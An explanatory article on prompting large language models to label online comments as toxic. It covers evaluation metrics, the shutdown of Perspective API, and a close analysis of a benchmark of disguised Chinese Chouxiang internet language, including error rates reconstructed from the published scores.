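# Large language models as content moderators: one-digit toxicity labels and where they go wrong

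## Toxicity labels, prompts and how mistakes are counted

Content moderation means deciding what happens to the posts, comments and messages people publish on a website or app. A moderator first judges whether a post breaks the rules, then can leave it up, take it down, put a warning over it, hold it for a second look or suspend its author. Large platforms receive far more posts than their staff could read, so software makes much of this first judgement. Increasingly, that software is a general-purpose large language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. The operator gives the model a post, asks whether it is toxic, and often accepts only a short label in reply, such as 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic.

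Setting up a language model to label toxicity can take a few minutes, but evaluating the labels takes much longer because the result depends on whose idea of toxicity is treated as correct and which mistakes are counted.

### What "toxic" means

Toxicity covers rude, abusive or hateful content. It is broader than hate speech, which attacks people over a protected characteristic such as race or religion. The closest thing to a common definition comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, whose *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

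Both halves of that definition have critics. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Redefining Toxicity*, object that rudeness varies with culture, person and situation. For example, some readers would call "I don't like you" toxic and others would not. They would rather measure how a community receives a post, using the share of replies that are negative. Replies can be counted, but a moderator who must act when a post first appears has none to count and would have to predict them. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, criticize the part about making people leave. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time those people spent on the site, so toxic content can hold an audience as well as drive it off. They also found that Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people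 leave, while its instructions to human raters let them apply the label for either reason alone.

Datasets define "toxic" slightly differently, so a model can be marked wrong simply for following a different definition from the one the raters used.

### A policy written as a prompt

The older way to automate moderation is to train a classifier. People label many thousands of example posts, engineers fit a model to those labels, and a change in the rules requires new labels and retraining. With a language model, the operator instead describes the task in ordinary words, and the model answers without labelled examples or further training. Researchers call this kind of instruction a zero-shot prompt.

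Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, gave the basic recipe: write down the rules, then send them to the model together with the text to be judged. (Willner had led trust and safety at OpenAI, and Chakrabarti civic integrity at Meta.) *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) gave the practice its name and described a fuller version that adds examples of allowed and forbidden posts, at which point the prompt is no longer zero-shot. An invented prompt for a cooking forum might run:

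> A comment is toxic if it insults, threatens or demeans a person or group. Criticism of a recipe is allowed, even if it is harsh.
>
> Comment: "This soup tastes like dishwater and whoever wrote it should be banned from kitchens."
>
> Answer 1 if the comment is toxic and 0 if it is not. Write nothing else.

The output is a single character, such as `1`. The first paragraph of the prompt is the policy, the second is the post, and the third sets the form of the answer so that other software can read it. As with any prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and produces one of them, which here is the verdict.

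The soup comment is a deliberately hard case. The first half harshly criticizes a recipe, which the policy allows. The second half is about a person and could be read as an insult or a joke. The policy does not settle which reading is right, so the model has to choose, and the `1` does not show how it chose. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) regard this as an inherent weakness of the method. A plain-language policy has to cover many kinds of harm and still fit in a prompt. It cannot anticipate every case, so the model fills the gaps each time it answers.

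Careful drafting closes some gaps in a policy. Willner and Chakrabarti recommend defining each key term, listing exclusions before inclusions, and putting the most common category first, because a model tends to sort a post into the first category that fits. In their experience, when a hate speech policy didn't list the protected groups, models overlooked some, such as gender, or protected groups the policy wasn't meant to cover, such as hobbyists. They gave this advice in January 2024, when they also judged general-purpose models too slow and expensive for live moderation.

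### The closure of Perspective

Until this year the usual tool for scoring toxicity was Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. A website sent it a comment and got back a number between 0 and 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, for customers that included the *New York Times*. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that use or study it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company took its last requests for access in February 2026 and will end the service on December 31, 2026. It won't directly help customers move to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

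Language models are taking on more moderation work. Discourse, which makes forum software, had a Perspective plugin and now advises its users to switch to general language-model tools. Researchers are switching too, and Meta began moving review work from people to language models on a large scale in 2026. Other sites now use guard models, which are language models trained specifically to classify content as safe or unsafe. Some of these, such as Google's ShieldGemma, also take their policy from the prompt.

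Perspective scores and prompted verdicts are produced quite differently, though they look interchangeable. Perspective is a dedicated classifier. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes its latest version, a single model for many languages. What it scores as toxic depends on its training data. According to documentation reproduced by ModsysML, a moderation tool, between three and ten people rated each training comment, and the label was the share who called it toxic, so six raters out of ten gave 0.6. Customers cannot change what the model Perspective uses counts as toxic and can only choose a threshold, perhaps holding every comment that scores 0.9 or more for a human to check.

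Perspective's documentation presents the score as a prediction of how many readers would find a comment toxic, so that 0.9 means nine in ten. Hartmann and colleagues disagree, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. They argue that a score reflects the model's confidence under that assumption, not how many people would agree. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) tends to support their view. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, but none of the study's raters found it toxic. Only about half of the comments in the highest score band were toxic by the raters' median judgement. Part of that gap comes from the study's fairly strict definition, which counted a comment as toxic only if it was rated "moderately toxic" or higher.

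With a prompted model, the operator can rewrite the definition of toxicity in a minute and can include the comment that a post was answering, which Perspective never took into account. But unless the prompt or the software is set up to produce a score, the operator can't easily raise or lower a threshold. Changing the definition also makes results harder to compare. *The Constant in HATE* (2024) labelled Reddit comments with Perspective, at a threshold of 0.75, and with a zero-shot GPT-4 prompt. The prompt told GPT-4 to count propaganda as toxic. Propaganda can be polite, so the two methods were partly measuring different things.

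Replacing Perspective with a large language model does not stop toxicity labels from shifting over time. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers, and when researchers rescored a well-known test set with a later version, the number of prompts labeled toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues warn that developers track versions of the prompts they write for language models no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of Perspective.

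### Gold labels

Researchers count a model's mistakes by comparing its answers with gold labels, which are human judgements, usually the majority vote of several raters. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 1.25 million news comments that raters had marked "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters chose "very toxic" or "toxic", and 7.6% of the comments did. About two thirds of the comments had exactly four raters. Two toxic votes were enough to label one of these comments toxic, while a comment with one toxic vote was labelled non-toxic, the same as a comment with none. Raters saw each comment without the one it replied to.

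People disagree a great deal about toxicity. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, 85% of comments drew some form of disagreement, and participants who all agreed that a comment was toxic still differed over whether it was, say, a threat or an insult. Some of this disagreement comes from vague definitions and missing context, and some from the raters' backgrounds and beliefs, which affect how they label borderline comments. Adding raters would make the majority label more stable, but it wouldn't show that the minority was wrong. Studies count a model's answer as a mistake when it differs from the gold label, which is only weak evidence of an error if the raters split two to two.

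### Counting mistakes

Comparing a model's labels with the gold labels sorts posts into four groups. A true positive (TP) is a toxic post that the model flags, and a false positive (FP) is a non-toxic post that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a toxic post that it misses. A true negative (TN) is a non-toxic post that it leaves alone. Suppose that a forum has 1,000 posts, of which 80 are toxic, and that a model flags 120 posts:

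| | Gold label: toxic | Gold label: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers 1 | 48 (TP) | 72 (FP) | 120 |
| Model answers 0 | 32 (FN) | 848 (TN) | 880 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four numbers.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all posts | 896 / 1,000 = 89.6% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 48 / 120 = 40% |
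| Recall, or true positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 48 / 80 = 60% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 72 / 920 = 7.8% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 32 / 80 = 40% |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / all posts | 120 / 1,000 = 12% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 96 / 200 = 0.48 |
| Matthews correlation (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa (κ) | (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) | 0.42 |

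The model labels nearly 90% of posts correctly, but three out of five of its flags are wrong. Its accuracy is high despite these errors because most posts are harmless and easy to label correctly. A program that answered 0 for every post on this forum would be 92% accurate, better than the model, but would catch no abuse.

Precision is low for the same reason. There are 11.5 non-toxic posts for every toxic one, so even a low false positive rate produces many false positives. Most of a model's flags will be correct on this data only if its true positive rate is more than 11.5 times its false positive rate, and for this model the ratio is 7.7. On a test set that is half toxic, the same true and false positive rates would give a precision of 88%. Precision figures should therefore be reported with the share of toxic posts in the test set.

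F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It ignores true negatives, so easy non-toxic posts cannot inflate it. Many papers instead report macro F1, which averages the F1 for the toxic class with the F1 for the non-toxic class. In the example, macro F1 is 0.71, much higher than the 0.48 for the toxic class alone, so a reader has to check which one a paper reports.

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. The observed agreement, p_o, is the accuracy, 0.896. The chance agreement, p_e, is what two labellers would reach if they flagged 12% and 8% of posts at random. They would both flag 0.12 × 0.08 of the posts and both pass 0.88 × 0.92, which adds up to 0.819. Kappa is the model's improvement over chance, 0.896 − 0.819 = 0.077, divided by the largest possible improvement, 1 − 0.819 = 0.181. The program that always answers 0 gets a kappa of 0. MCC is the correlation coefficient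 applied to two columns of zeros and ones. Both measures run from −1 to 1, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance, and they give the same value whenever the model flags as many posts as the gold labels do.

Real results can look worse than the invented ones. Yue and Vance gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 a zero-shot prompt that included the raters' definitions and asked for a single-letter answer. Haiku flagged 22.3% of the news comments, with a true positive rate of 65.1%, a false positive rate of 18.8% and a kappa of 0.25. Those rates imply an accuracy of about 80% and a precision of about 22%, so nearly four in five of its flags fell on comments with a non-toxic gold label.

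Human raters do not score especially well either. Yue and Vance drew one rater at random for each comment and compared that rater with the majority of the others. The single rater had a true positive rate of 59.5%, a false positive rate of 6.5% and a kappa of 0.43, which is close to the invented model above. A kappa near 1 is not a sensible target when a single human rater reaches less than half of that. Haiku's kappa is still well below the human one, mostly because it flags too many comments.

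### Silenced speech and standing abuse

False positives and false negatives hurt different people. A false positive can remove a legitimate comment, and repeated false positives can lead its author to stop posting. A false negative leaves abuse where its target will read it. Accuracy counts both errors equally, though few platforms would say they are equally bad.

In the example, deleting whatever the model flags removes 48 abusive posts and 72 harmless ones. This is better than leaving everything up only if keeping an abusive post does more than one and a half times the harm of removing a legitimate one. Someone running a support group for teenagers might readily accept that it does, while the editor of a political forum might not. The harm also depends on what follows a flag. If flagged posts only go to a human reviewer, the 72 mistakes take up some of the reviewer's time and may delay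 the posts. Jigsaw's documentation warned customers against using Perspective for fully automated moderation.

A system can also make both kinds of mistake often. In 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, cited documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta. They showed that the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language posts 77% of the time, while its systems often failed to catch hate speech that broke Meta's own rules. EFF's wording fits two of the measures above. If 77% is the share of nonviolent posts that the software deleted, it is a very high false positive rate. If it is the share of deletions that were wrong, precision was 23%, about the same as Haiku's.

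Appeals are the usual remedy for a wrongful deletion, and EFF wants humans to decide them promptly and let the post's author supply context the software lacked. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) goes further, treating appeals and deliberation as part of moderation itself because a post's meaning depends on its time, setting and intention. Appeals don't help with false negatives, which come to light only when someone who has already read the abuse reports it.

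## A one-digit prompt tested on Chinese Chouxiang language

The invented cooking-forum prompt contained a policy, a comment and a rule about the form of the answer. Some prompts also tell the model to work out what a disguised text really says, and then what the speaker meant by it. *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tests a prompt that has all of these parts and still accepts only a 0 or a 1. The test material is Chouxiang language, a style of Chinese internet writing that replaces ordinary words with emoji, soundalikes and odd symbols. The test is hard because people use the same disguises to insult strangers and to joke with friends.

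### Where Chouxiang language comes from

*Chouxiang* (抽象) is the ordinary Chinese word for "abstract". Lin and colleagues trace the style to the livestreaming platform Douyu, where the streamer Li Gan liked to call things "truly abstract", meaning that they made no sense. Douyu eventually banned Li permanently, and his associate Sun Xiaochuan took a pay cut as a result. When a viewer mocked Sun's gloomy face during a stream, he lost his temper and swore at his audience for five minutes. The recording spread widely under the name "Chouxiang Bible". Its heavy profanity kept setting off automated censorship, so people quoting it began replacing the banned words with emoji.

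The style therefore developed partly as a way around moderation software, but it is now also a wider youth subculture. Sixth Tone, an English-language outlet that covers China, describes absurd humor, puns and inside jokes that have spread far beyond their original message boards, with help from public figures such as the Go player Ke Jie. People who abuse nobody also use the style to avoid attention. *Making Sense of Nonsense* (2026), a thesis at Duke University, studies queer influencers on the apps Douyin and RedNote who use it to get around surveillance. A moderation system that treated disguise itself as a sign of abuse would silence them too.

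Lin and colleagues sort the disguises into three kinds:

| Kind | How the writer hides the word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Homophonic | Uses a character, number or emoji that sounds like it | 主包 (*zhǔ bāo*) for 主播 (*zhǔ bō*), "streamer" |
| Visual | Splits a character into parts, turns the text upside down, or picks an emoji that looks like the thing meant | 彳亍口巴 for 行吧, "that's OK" |
| Semantic | Uses an emoji for the thing it depicts, or a dialect spelling | 滚粗克 (*gǔn cū kè*) for 滚出去, "get out" |

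A single sentence can involve several substitutions. One of the paper's examples means "Young man, are you out of your mind?", which in standard Chinese is *xiǎo huǒzi nǐ bú yào mìng le*. The writer replaces *huǒ* with a flame emoji, because the word for fire sounds the same, and *zi* with the character for juice, *zhī*. A circled 8, *bā*, stands for *bù*, "not". The sentence ends with a chili pepper, *làjiāo*, which the reader must shorten to *là* and then hear as the particle *le*. Read literally, the sentence is something like "small fire juice you 8 want life pepper".

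The annotators labelled this sentence non-toxic. A model that decodes it correctly might still label it toxic, because the restored words literally ask whether the young man no longer wants to live, which could look like a threat. The model also has to recognize that the speaker is only teasing or scolding him.

### The Mouse benchmark

Lin and colleagues' test set, Mouse, has 1,099 items. Some were collected by keyword search from Chinese platforms such as Baidu Tieba, Bilibili and Weibo, and others were written for the test set by people fluent in the style. Each item comes with a translation into standard Chinese and labels for the kinds of disguise it contains, the speaker's intent, and toxicity (0 or 1).

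Eighteen native speakers who use the style themselves annotated the items. Three of them labelled each item independently, and the majority label became the gold label. Four long-standing members of the community then reviewed the whole set and judged the toxicity labels appropriate for 94% of the items. That is reassuring, though accepting someone else's label is easier than arriving at the same one independently. Lin and colleagues do not report how often the three annotators agreed.

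The intent taxonomy has eight classes:

- comment, such as a complaint or praise
- emotional expression
- general statement
- sexualized reference
- joke or meme
- group identity
- urging
- other

None of these classes means "attack". An insult or a friendly remark could count as a comment or an emotional expression, so the intent label doesn't settle whether an item is toxic. The classes also overlap. In the paper's data table, the intent of the sentence about the young man is "comment", but in an overview diagram it is "making a joke/meme". Three annotators choosing among eight classes can each pick a different one, and the paper has no rule for cases without a majority.

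The benchmark has six tasks. The model translates each item into standard Chinese, identifies the kinds of disguise and the intent, and judges toxicity. On two smaller sets of 100 items each, it also picks the right meaning of an expression from three options and chooses the expression that best fills a gap in a conversation. For every task except translation, the model must answer with only a label.

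### The toxicity prompt, line by line

The prompt is in Chinese, and the paper gives an English version beside it. The prompt first tells the model it is a content safety expert for Chouxiang language. Then it defines the style and lists the three kinds of disguise with their variants, from dialect and mathematical formulas to words played backwards. This gives the model advance notice that the text probably has something hidden in it.

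The prompt then instructs the model to decide whether the text is "toxic" and to carry out three steps as an "internal judgment".

In the first step, decoding, the model should find and restore disguised words, and the prompt gives examples of each type. NMSL abbreviates a curse on the reader's mother. *Shadiao* and *caonima* are written with characters that mean "sand sculpture" and "grass mud horse" but sound like obscene insults. *Sha.ren* is the phrase for killing someone, with a dot in the middle to defeat keyword filters. The last example is an emoji. All four written examples are abusive or violent rather than ordinary words such as "streamer", even though much of the benchmark decodes into harmless chat. These examples could lead a model to expect abuse, but Lin and colleagues did not test others.

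In the second step, the model infers the "true intent" of the restored text in its current context. But the prompt includes only a single text, without the surrounding conversation or any information about who is speaking to whom. It also doesn't list the eight intent classes, which appear only in the separate prompt for the intent task.

The third step is the rule for the verdict. Abuse, personal attacks, hate speech, threats of violence, sexual harassment and "extremely malicious sarcasm" are toxic. Normal conversation, statements of fact, jokes without malice, self-deprecation and positive content are not. The prompt's two examples of self-deprecation are "I am so weak", which a player might say after losing badly, and "dying of laughter", which isn't self-deprecating and is probably there because it contains the word "die".

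Neither of the rule's lists covers sarcasm that is malicious but not extremely so, or crude sexual remarks that harass nobody, although sexualized references have their own intent class. Even where the rule is clear, it often depends on malice, so the same sentence can be a harmless joke from one speaker and toxic sarcasm from another. If the model misreads the disguise, it can get the second step wrong, and that error can lead to another in the third.

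The prompt then instructs the model to output a single digit and forbids explanations, punctuation or any other text. It ends with the item and the word "Toxicity:", so that the next thing the model writes is the label.

### Three steps and nowhere to write them

A person could easily follow this prompt by thinking first and then writing down a number, but for a language model, the instruction to think conflicts with the instruction to answer with a single digit.

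A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) by passing all the text so far through a fixed number of layers of computation. It then adds that token to the text it processes for the next one, so it can use the steps it has already written. A model that has written out the decoded sentence "Young man, are you out of your mind?" can use it to judge the intent, then use that judgment to reach a verdict. If the first token has to be 0 or 1, the model has to decode the message, judge the intent and reach a verdict within the computation that produces that one token.

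A model may well be able to do some of this decoding within a one-digit answer. If it has seen NMSL thousands of times in training, it doesn't need to spell it out to recognize it as a curse. A chain such as pepper, *làjiāo*, *là*, *le* is harder to decode, particularly when the same sentence has three other substitutions.

Many recent models have a separate reasoning phase, where they write notes before answering. With this phase switched on, a model can decode the text and analyze the intent in its notes, and the single-digit rule applies only to its final answer. The same prompt can therefore amount to quite different tasks, depending on a setting outside the prompt.

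Lin and colleagues do not report the reasoning setting for any of the fourteen models they tested, but it can be partly inferred for GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model does no separate reasoning unless the developer asks for it, and it accepts a temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, only while reasoning is off. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for at least the models they ran on their own machines. If they sent GPT-5.2 the same temperature or left its defaults alone, its reasoning was off. It therefore probably had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. When reasoning is off, OpenAI advises developers to encourage the model to outline its steps before it answers, which the one-digit rule prevents.

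Alibaba's Qwen3 models do reason by default. But Lin and colleagues limited output to 128 tokens, roughly a short paragraph, for the models they ran themselves. A model that reasoned at any length would have hit that limit before giving its digit, so they probably switched reasoning off for the Qwen3 models too.

It is harder to tell whether ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 reasoned before answering. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) lists four thinking modes, from none to high, and any of them could have been in use. Doubao had the highest toxicity accuracy, and if it was the only model able to reason before giving its digit, that may explain part of its lead.

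Lin and colleagues tried only one toxicity prompt, so the effects of its steps and of the digit rule are unknown. They report no version without the decoding step or the intent step, and none that let the model explain its answer. Other researchers have varied the answer format, but on other material.

### What the models scored

The table gives the main results for the five largest models and for two smaller Qwen3 models that come up again below.

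| Model | Toxicity accuracy | Toxicity F1 | Toxicity MCC | Intent, balanced accuracy | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 0.751 | 0.687 | 0.500 | 0.317 | 0.448 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.731 | 0.728 | 0.471 | 0.255 | 0.494 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.404 | 0.280 | 0.441 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.655 | 0.683 | 0.349 | 0.263 | 0.404 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.622 | 0.663 | 0.292 | 0.201 | 0.227 |
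| Qwen3-14B | 0.656 | 0.626 | 0.308 | 0.173 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.605 | 0.637 | 0.243 | 0.189 | 0.209 |

Balanced accuracy is the share of items the model gets right in each class, averaged across classes so common ones don't dominate the score. Guessing at random among eight intents would give 0.125. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the translations, giving two points for a translation that kept the full meaning and the key terms, one point for a partly correct translation and none for a wrong one. Lin and colleagues then scaled the average to run from 0 to 1.

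These scores are for models from early 2026, and newer models may do considerably better. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) covers the successor to the Doubao model, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends GPT-6.2 where developers would once have used GPT-5.2.

Doubao ranks first on accuracy but third on F1, behind DeepSeek and GPT-5.2, because it makes a different kind of mistake.

### Recovering the error rates

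Lin and colleagues do not report false positive or false negative rates. Their three toxicity scores are enough to work them out, however.

Let all quantities be shares of the whole test set, and let e be the share of items that the model gets wrong, so that e = 1 − accuracy = FP + FN. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + e), which rearranges to:

TP = F1 × e / (2 × (1 − F1))

For Doubao, e is 0.249, so TP is 0.687 × 0.249 / (2 × 0.313), or 0.273. The true negatives are the rest of the correct answers, 0.751 − 0.273 = 0.478. False positives and false negatives together make up the remaining 0.249. Given the MCC, one of them is about 0.07 and the other about 0.18.

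Accuracy, F1 and MCC can't distinguish false positives from false negatives, because all three stay the same if the two are swapped. If Doubao missed 0.18 and wrongly flagged 0.07, toxic items make up 0.273 + 0.18, or about 45% of the test set. If those two figures are swapped, toxic items make up about 34%.

Comparing the models' scores shows which toxic share is correct, because all the models judged the same items. DeepSeek's scores fit a toxic share of either 45% or 54%, GPT-5.2's fit 45% or 56%, and Qwen3-Max's fit 45% or 63%. Only 45% fits all of them. A test set with 500 toxic and 599 non-toxic texts (45.5% toxic) reproduces all three published scores for all fourteen models to three decimal places. With 499 or 501 toxic texts, at least one model's scores no longer fit.

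The error rates are calculated from those totals and the published scores. The counts for DeepSeek and Qwen3-14B could be off by one item.

| Model | Toxic texts missed (of 500) | Non-toxic texts flagged (of 599) | False negative rate | False positive rate | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 199 | 75 | 40% | 13% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 104 | 192 | 21% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 111 | 225 | 22% | 38% | 56% |
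| Qwen3-Max | 91 | 288 | 18% | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 92 | 323 | 18% | 54% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | 184 | 194 | 37% | 32% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 120 | 314 | 24% | 52% | 63% |

The calculation assumes that every item received a 0 or a 1 and that the published F1 is for the toxic class. Both assumptions are probably right, because fourteen sets of scores would be unlikely to fit the same 500 items if either were wrong.

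Doubao and DeepSeek have almost the same accuracy but make a different mix of errors. DeepSeek catches 95 more toxic texts than Doubao and wrongly flags 117 more harmless ones. It is the better choice only for an operator who considers a missed toxic text at least 1.2 times as bad as a wrongly flagged harmless one. The other large models flag texts even more readily. Qwen3-Max flags nearly half of the harmless texts, and Mistral-Large-3 flags more than half.

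Much of this is hard to see in the F1 scores. A program that always answered 1 would score 0.625 on this test set, about the same as Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-4B, one of the smallest models tested, came close to doing this. By the same calculation, it flagged 1,080 of the 1,099 texts and missed only one toxic text, with a false positive rate of 97%. Its F1 was 0.632, only 0.055 below Doubao's.

Mouse also contains far more toxic text than an ordinary comment section. Of its items, 45.5% are toxic, and four out of five of Doubao's flags are correct, as are two out of three of DeepSeek's. If both models had the same error rates on the news comments that Yue and Vance used, of which 7.6% were toxic, only 28% of Doubao's flags and 17% of DeepSeek's would be correct. The models would probably make fewer mistakes on news comments, because most are plainer than Chouxiang language. But on a message board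 where people write in Chouxiang language, harmless jokes could easily make up most of what the models flag.

### Do the models decode before they judge?

The models are much better at judging toxicity than at translating the text and identifying its intent, the two skills on which the prompt tells them to base that judgment. The best toxicity accuracy is 0.751, while the best translation score is 0.494 and the best intent score is 0.317. These scores are not enough to establish that the models skip the two steps and guess from the look of the text.

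Part of the accuracy gap arises because random guessing gets half of the toxicity labels right but only one in eight intents. MCC makes the two tasks easier to compare because 0 means chance in both. Doubao's MCC is 0.500 for toxicity and 0.218 for intent, so it is still clearly worse at intent, but by less than the accuracy figures suggest.

The intent task also differs from the prompt's second step. Judging toxicity mainly requires telling malice from play, while the intent task requires telling a comment from an emotional expression or a general statement. The paper itself gives two different intents for the sentence about the young man, and Lin and colleagues did not measure how well people do on this task, so some of the low scores may reflect vague classes. A model could also do badly on this task and still be good at spotting malice.

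The translation scores give more information about the decoding step. DeepSeek translated 44.9% of the items with full marks and judged toxicity correctly on 73.1%, so on at least 28% of the items it gave the right verdict without a full translation. A correct digit therefore doesn't require complete decoding. Sometimes one recognizable swear word is enough, and some correct verdicts are luck. But a model that restores half of a sentence and then judges it has still followed the first step, if imperfectly. In the translation task, the models could also write out their reading word by word, which they couldn't do in the toxicity task. If they had no reasoning phase, their silent decoding was probably no better than their written translations.

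Every model that Lin and colleagues evaluated also translated disguised toxic texts less well than disguised harmless ones. They suggest this is because people who want to evade moderation disguise their words more heavily. Alternatively, models may soften obscene language when they translate it, which would lower their scores. If the first explanation is right, the decoding step works worst on the texts it was meant for. Models translated better when they recognized that a text contained soundalikes, but recognizing other kinds of disguise made no such difference. Visual tricks were the hardest to undo.

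DeepSeek graded the translations, including its own, which might have helped it rank first. Human experts scored 150 of the items, and their scores agreed closely with DeepSeek's, with a weighted kappa (which counts near misses as partial agreement) of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. A large bias is therefore unlikely, but a slight one could explain DeepSeek's small lead over Doubao.

The models did barely better than chance when asked which kinds of disguise a text contained. GPT-5.2 had the best balanced accuracy, 0.562, where guessing gives 0.5. Lin and colleagues think that models handle toxicity better because earlier research on this kind of Chinese concentrated on abuse, which made models sensitive to it. They don't test this explanation. A simpler one is that a model could understand a disguised text without being able to name the type of disguise, just as people often understand a pun without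 being able to say what type it is.

The high false positive rates also have more than one possible explanation. DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 may have flagged many friendly jokes because they reacted to rude-looking fragments without interpreting the whole sentence, or because they understood the jokes but applied a broader definition of malice than the annotators did.

The benchmark allows a better test because the same items have both a translation score and a toxicity verdict. One could check whether a model's verdicts are more accurate on the texts it translated correctly. If they are not, the decoding step can hardly be contributing much. Lin and colleagues have released their data but do not report this comparison. Even a clear link would leave some doubt, since texts that are easy to translate may also be easy to judge. Running the prompt with and without its first two steps would avoid that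 problem.

### "Overthinking" in the larger Qwen3 model

Larger models generally did better on Mouse, but Lin and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B did worse than the smaller Qwen3-14B on most tasks. They call this an "overthinking" effect and believe the larger model makes mistakes because it reasons too much about hidden meanings, while the smaller one simply reads the emoji.

The paper's own results only partly support this, since Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B each lead on three tasks. Qwen3-14B does better on translation, the kinds of disguise and toxicity accuracy. Qwen3-32B does better on intent and on both multiple-choice tasks, by nine points in one and ten in the other.

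The evidence for overthinking is a table of seven translations. One text invites the reader to come in and smell some socks, with an emoji for the socks. Qwen3-14B translated it correctly, but Qwen3-32B wrote "garlic". Another text asks a streamer to hurry up and start the show. Qwen3-32B gave the opening of an unrelated tongue twister about eight hundred soldiers, and Qwen3-14B also got it wrong, writing about a pig. These mistakes could just as well come from failing to recognize an emoji as from reasoning too much about it. If Lin and colleagues switched off the reasoning phase, as the 128-token limit suggests, there was no written reasoning to inspect for overthinking.

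According to the reconstructed error rates, Qwen3-32B caught 64 more toxic texts than the smaller model but wrongly flagged 120 more harmless ones. It labeled texts toxic more readily, which raised its F1 slightly but lowered its accuracy by five points. It may have read malice into innocent jokes by overthinking them, or it may have had a lower threshold for answering 1.

### How well people do

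Lin and colleagues tested people only on filling gaps in conversations. Three participants who knew Chouxiang culture got 95% right, and two who didn't got 64%. The best model, Doubao, got 78%, GPT-5.2 got 56% and DeepSeek got 53%. Five participants are very few, but the difference between the two groups is large, and these three models scored well below the people who knew the culture.

No such comparison exists for toxicity, so it is hard to say how good an accuracy of 75% is. The review of the labels gives a rough idea of the room for improvement. The reviewers objected to about 6% of the toxicity labels, while Doubao disagreed with about 25%, so disputed labels could explain at most about a quarter of Doubao's mistakes. But an individual insider labelling the texts from scratch might also disagree with the majority fairly often, and measuring how often would show how far the models have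 to go.

Lin and colleagues also do not report how often the models flagged self-deprecation or missed extremely malicious sarcasm, the cases for which the prompt has special rules. Breaking the mistakes down by intent class would help only a little, because the taxonomy puts sarcasm under "comment" with praise and has no class for self-deprecation. To count these mistakes, someone would first have to mark which of the 1,099 texts are sarcastic or self-deprecating.

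## What a label-only answer costs

A one-digit rule like the one in the Chouxiang prompt lets a model produce a verdict with little computation and makes it easy for other software to read, but it may also make the verdict worse. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether limiting a model's answer reduces its accuracy. Some of the confusion comes from mixing up three ways of getting a label from a model.

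### Asking, enforcing and reading

The probability that a model assigns to each possible next token comes from a score, z. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each by the total gives the probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

At a temperature of 0, the software picks the most probable token. Suppose a model reads the cooking-forum prompt with the soup comment and gives "This" a probability of 45%, "1" 27%, "0" 20%, and all other tokens a combined 8%.

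The simplest approach is to ask for a digit, as that prompt does. The request usually makes the digits much more probable, but other tokens remain possible. Here "This" is still the most probable token, so the reply would begin with something like "This comment insults", which software expecting a digit couldn't use.

The operator can instead enforce the digit with constrained generation (often called "constrained decoding"), which blocks every token except the permitted ones. The software sets the probability of "This" and every other blocked token to zero, then rescales the probabilities of the two digits so that they add up to 1. The probability of "1" rises from 27% to 27/47, or 57.4%, and the answer is `1`. The model now always returns a digit, even when it would otherwise have written something else.

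The third approach is to read the probability of the label and let the operator decide what to do with it. This needs only the scores of the two digits:

p(1) = exp(z1) / (exp(z0) + exp(z1))

If z1 = 1.2 and z0 = 0.9, then p(1) = 3.320 / (2.460 + 3.320) = 0.574, the same as in the soup example. An operator who flags everything above 0.5 would flag this comment, but one with a threshold of 0.7 would not. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, which is 0.3 here, and reaching 0.7 would take a gap of about 0.85, or ln(0.7/0.3). An operator who sees only the label `1` can't tell whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99.

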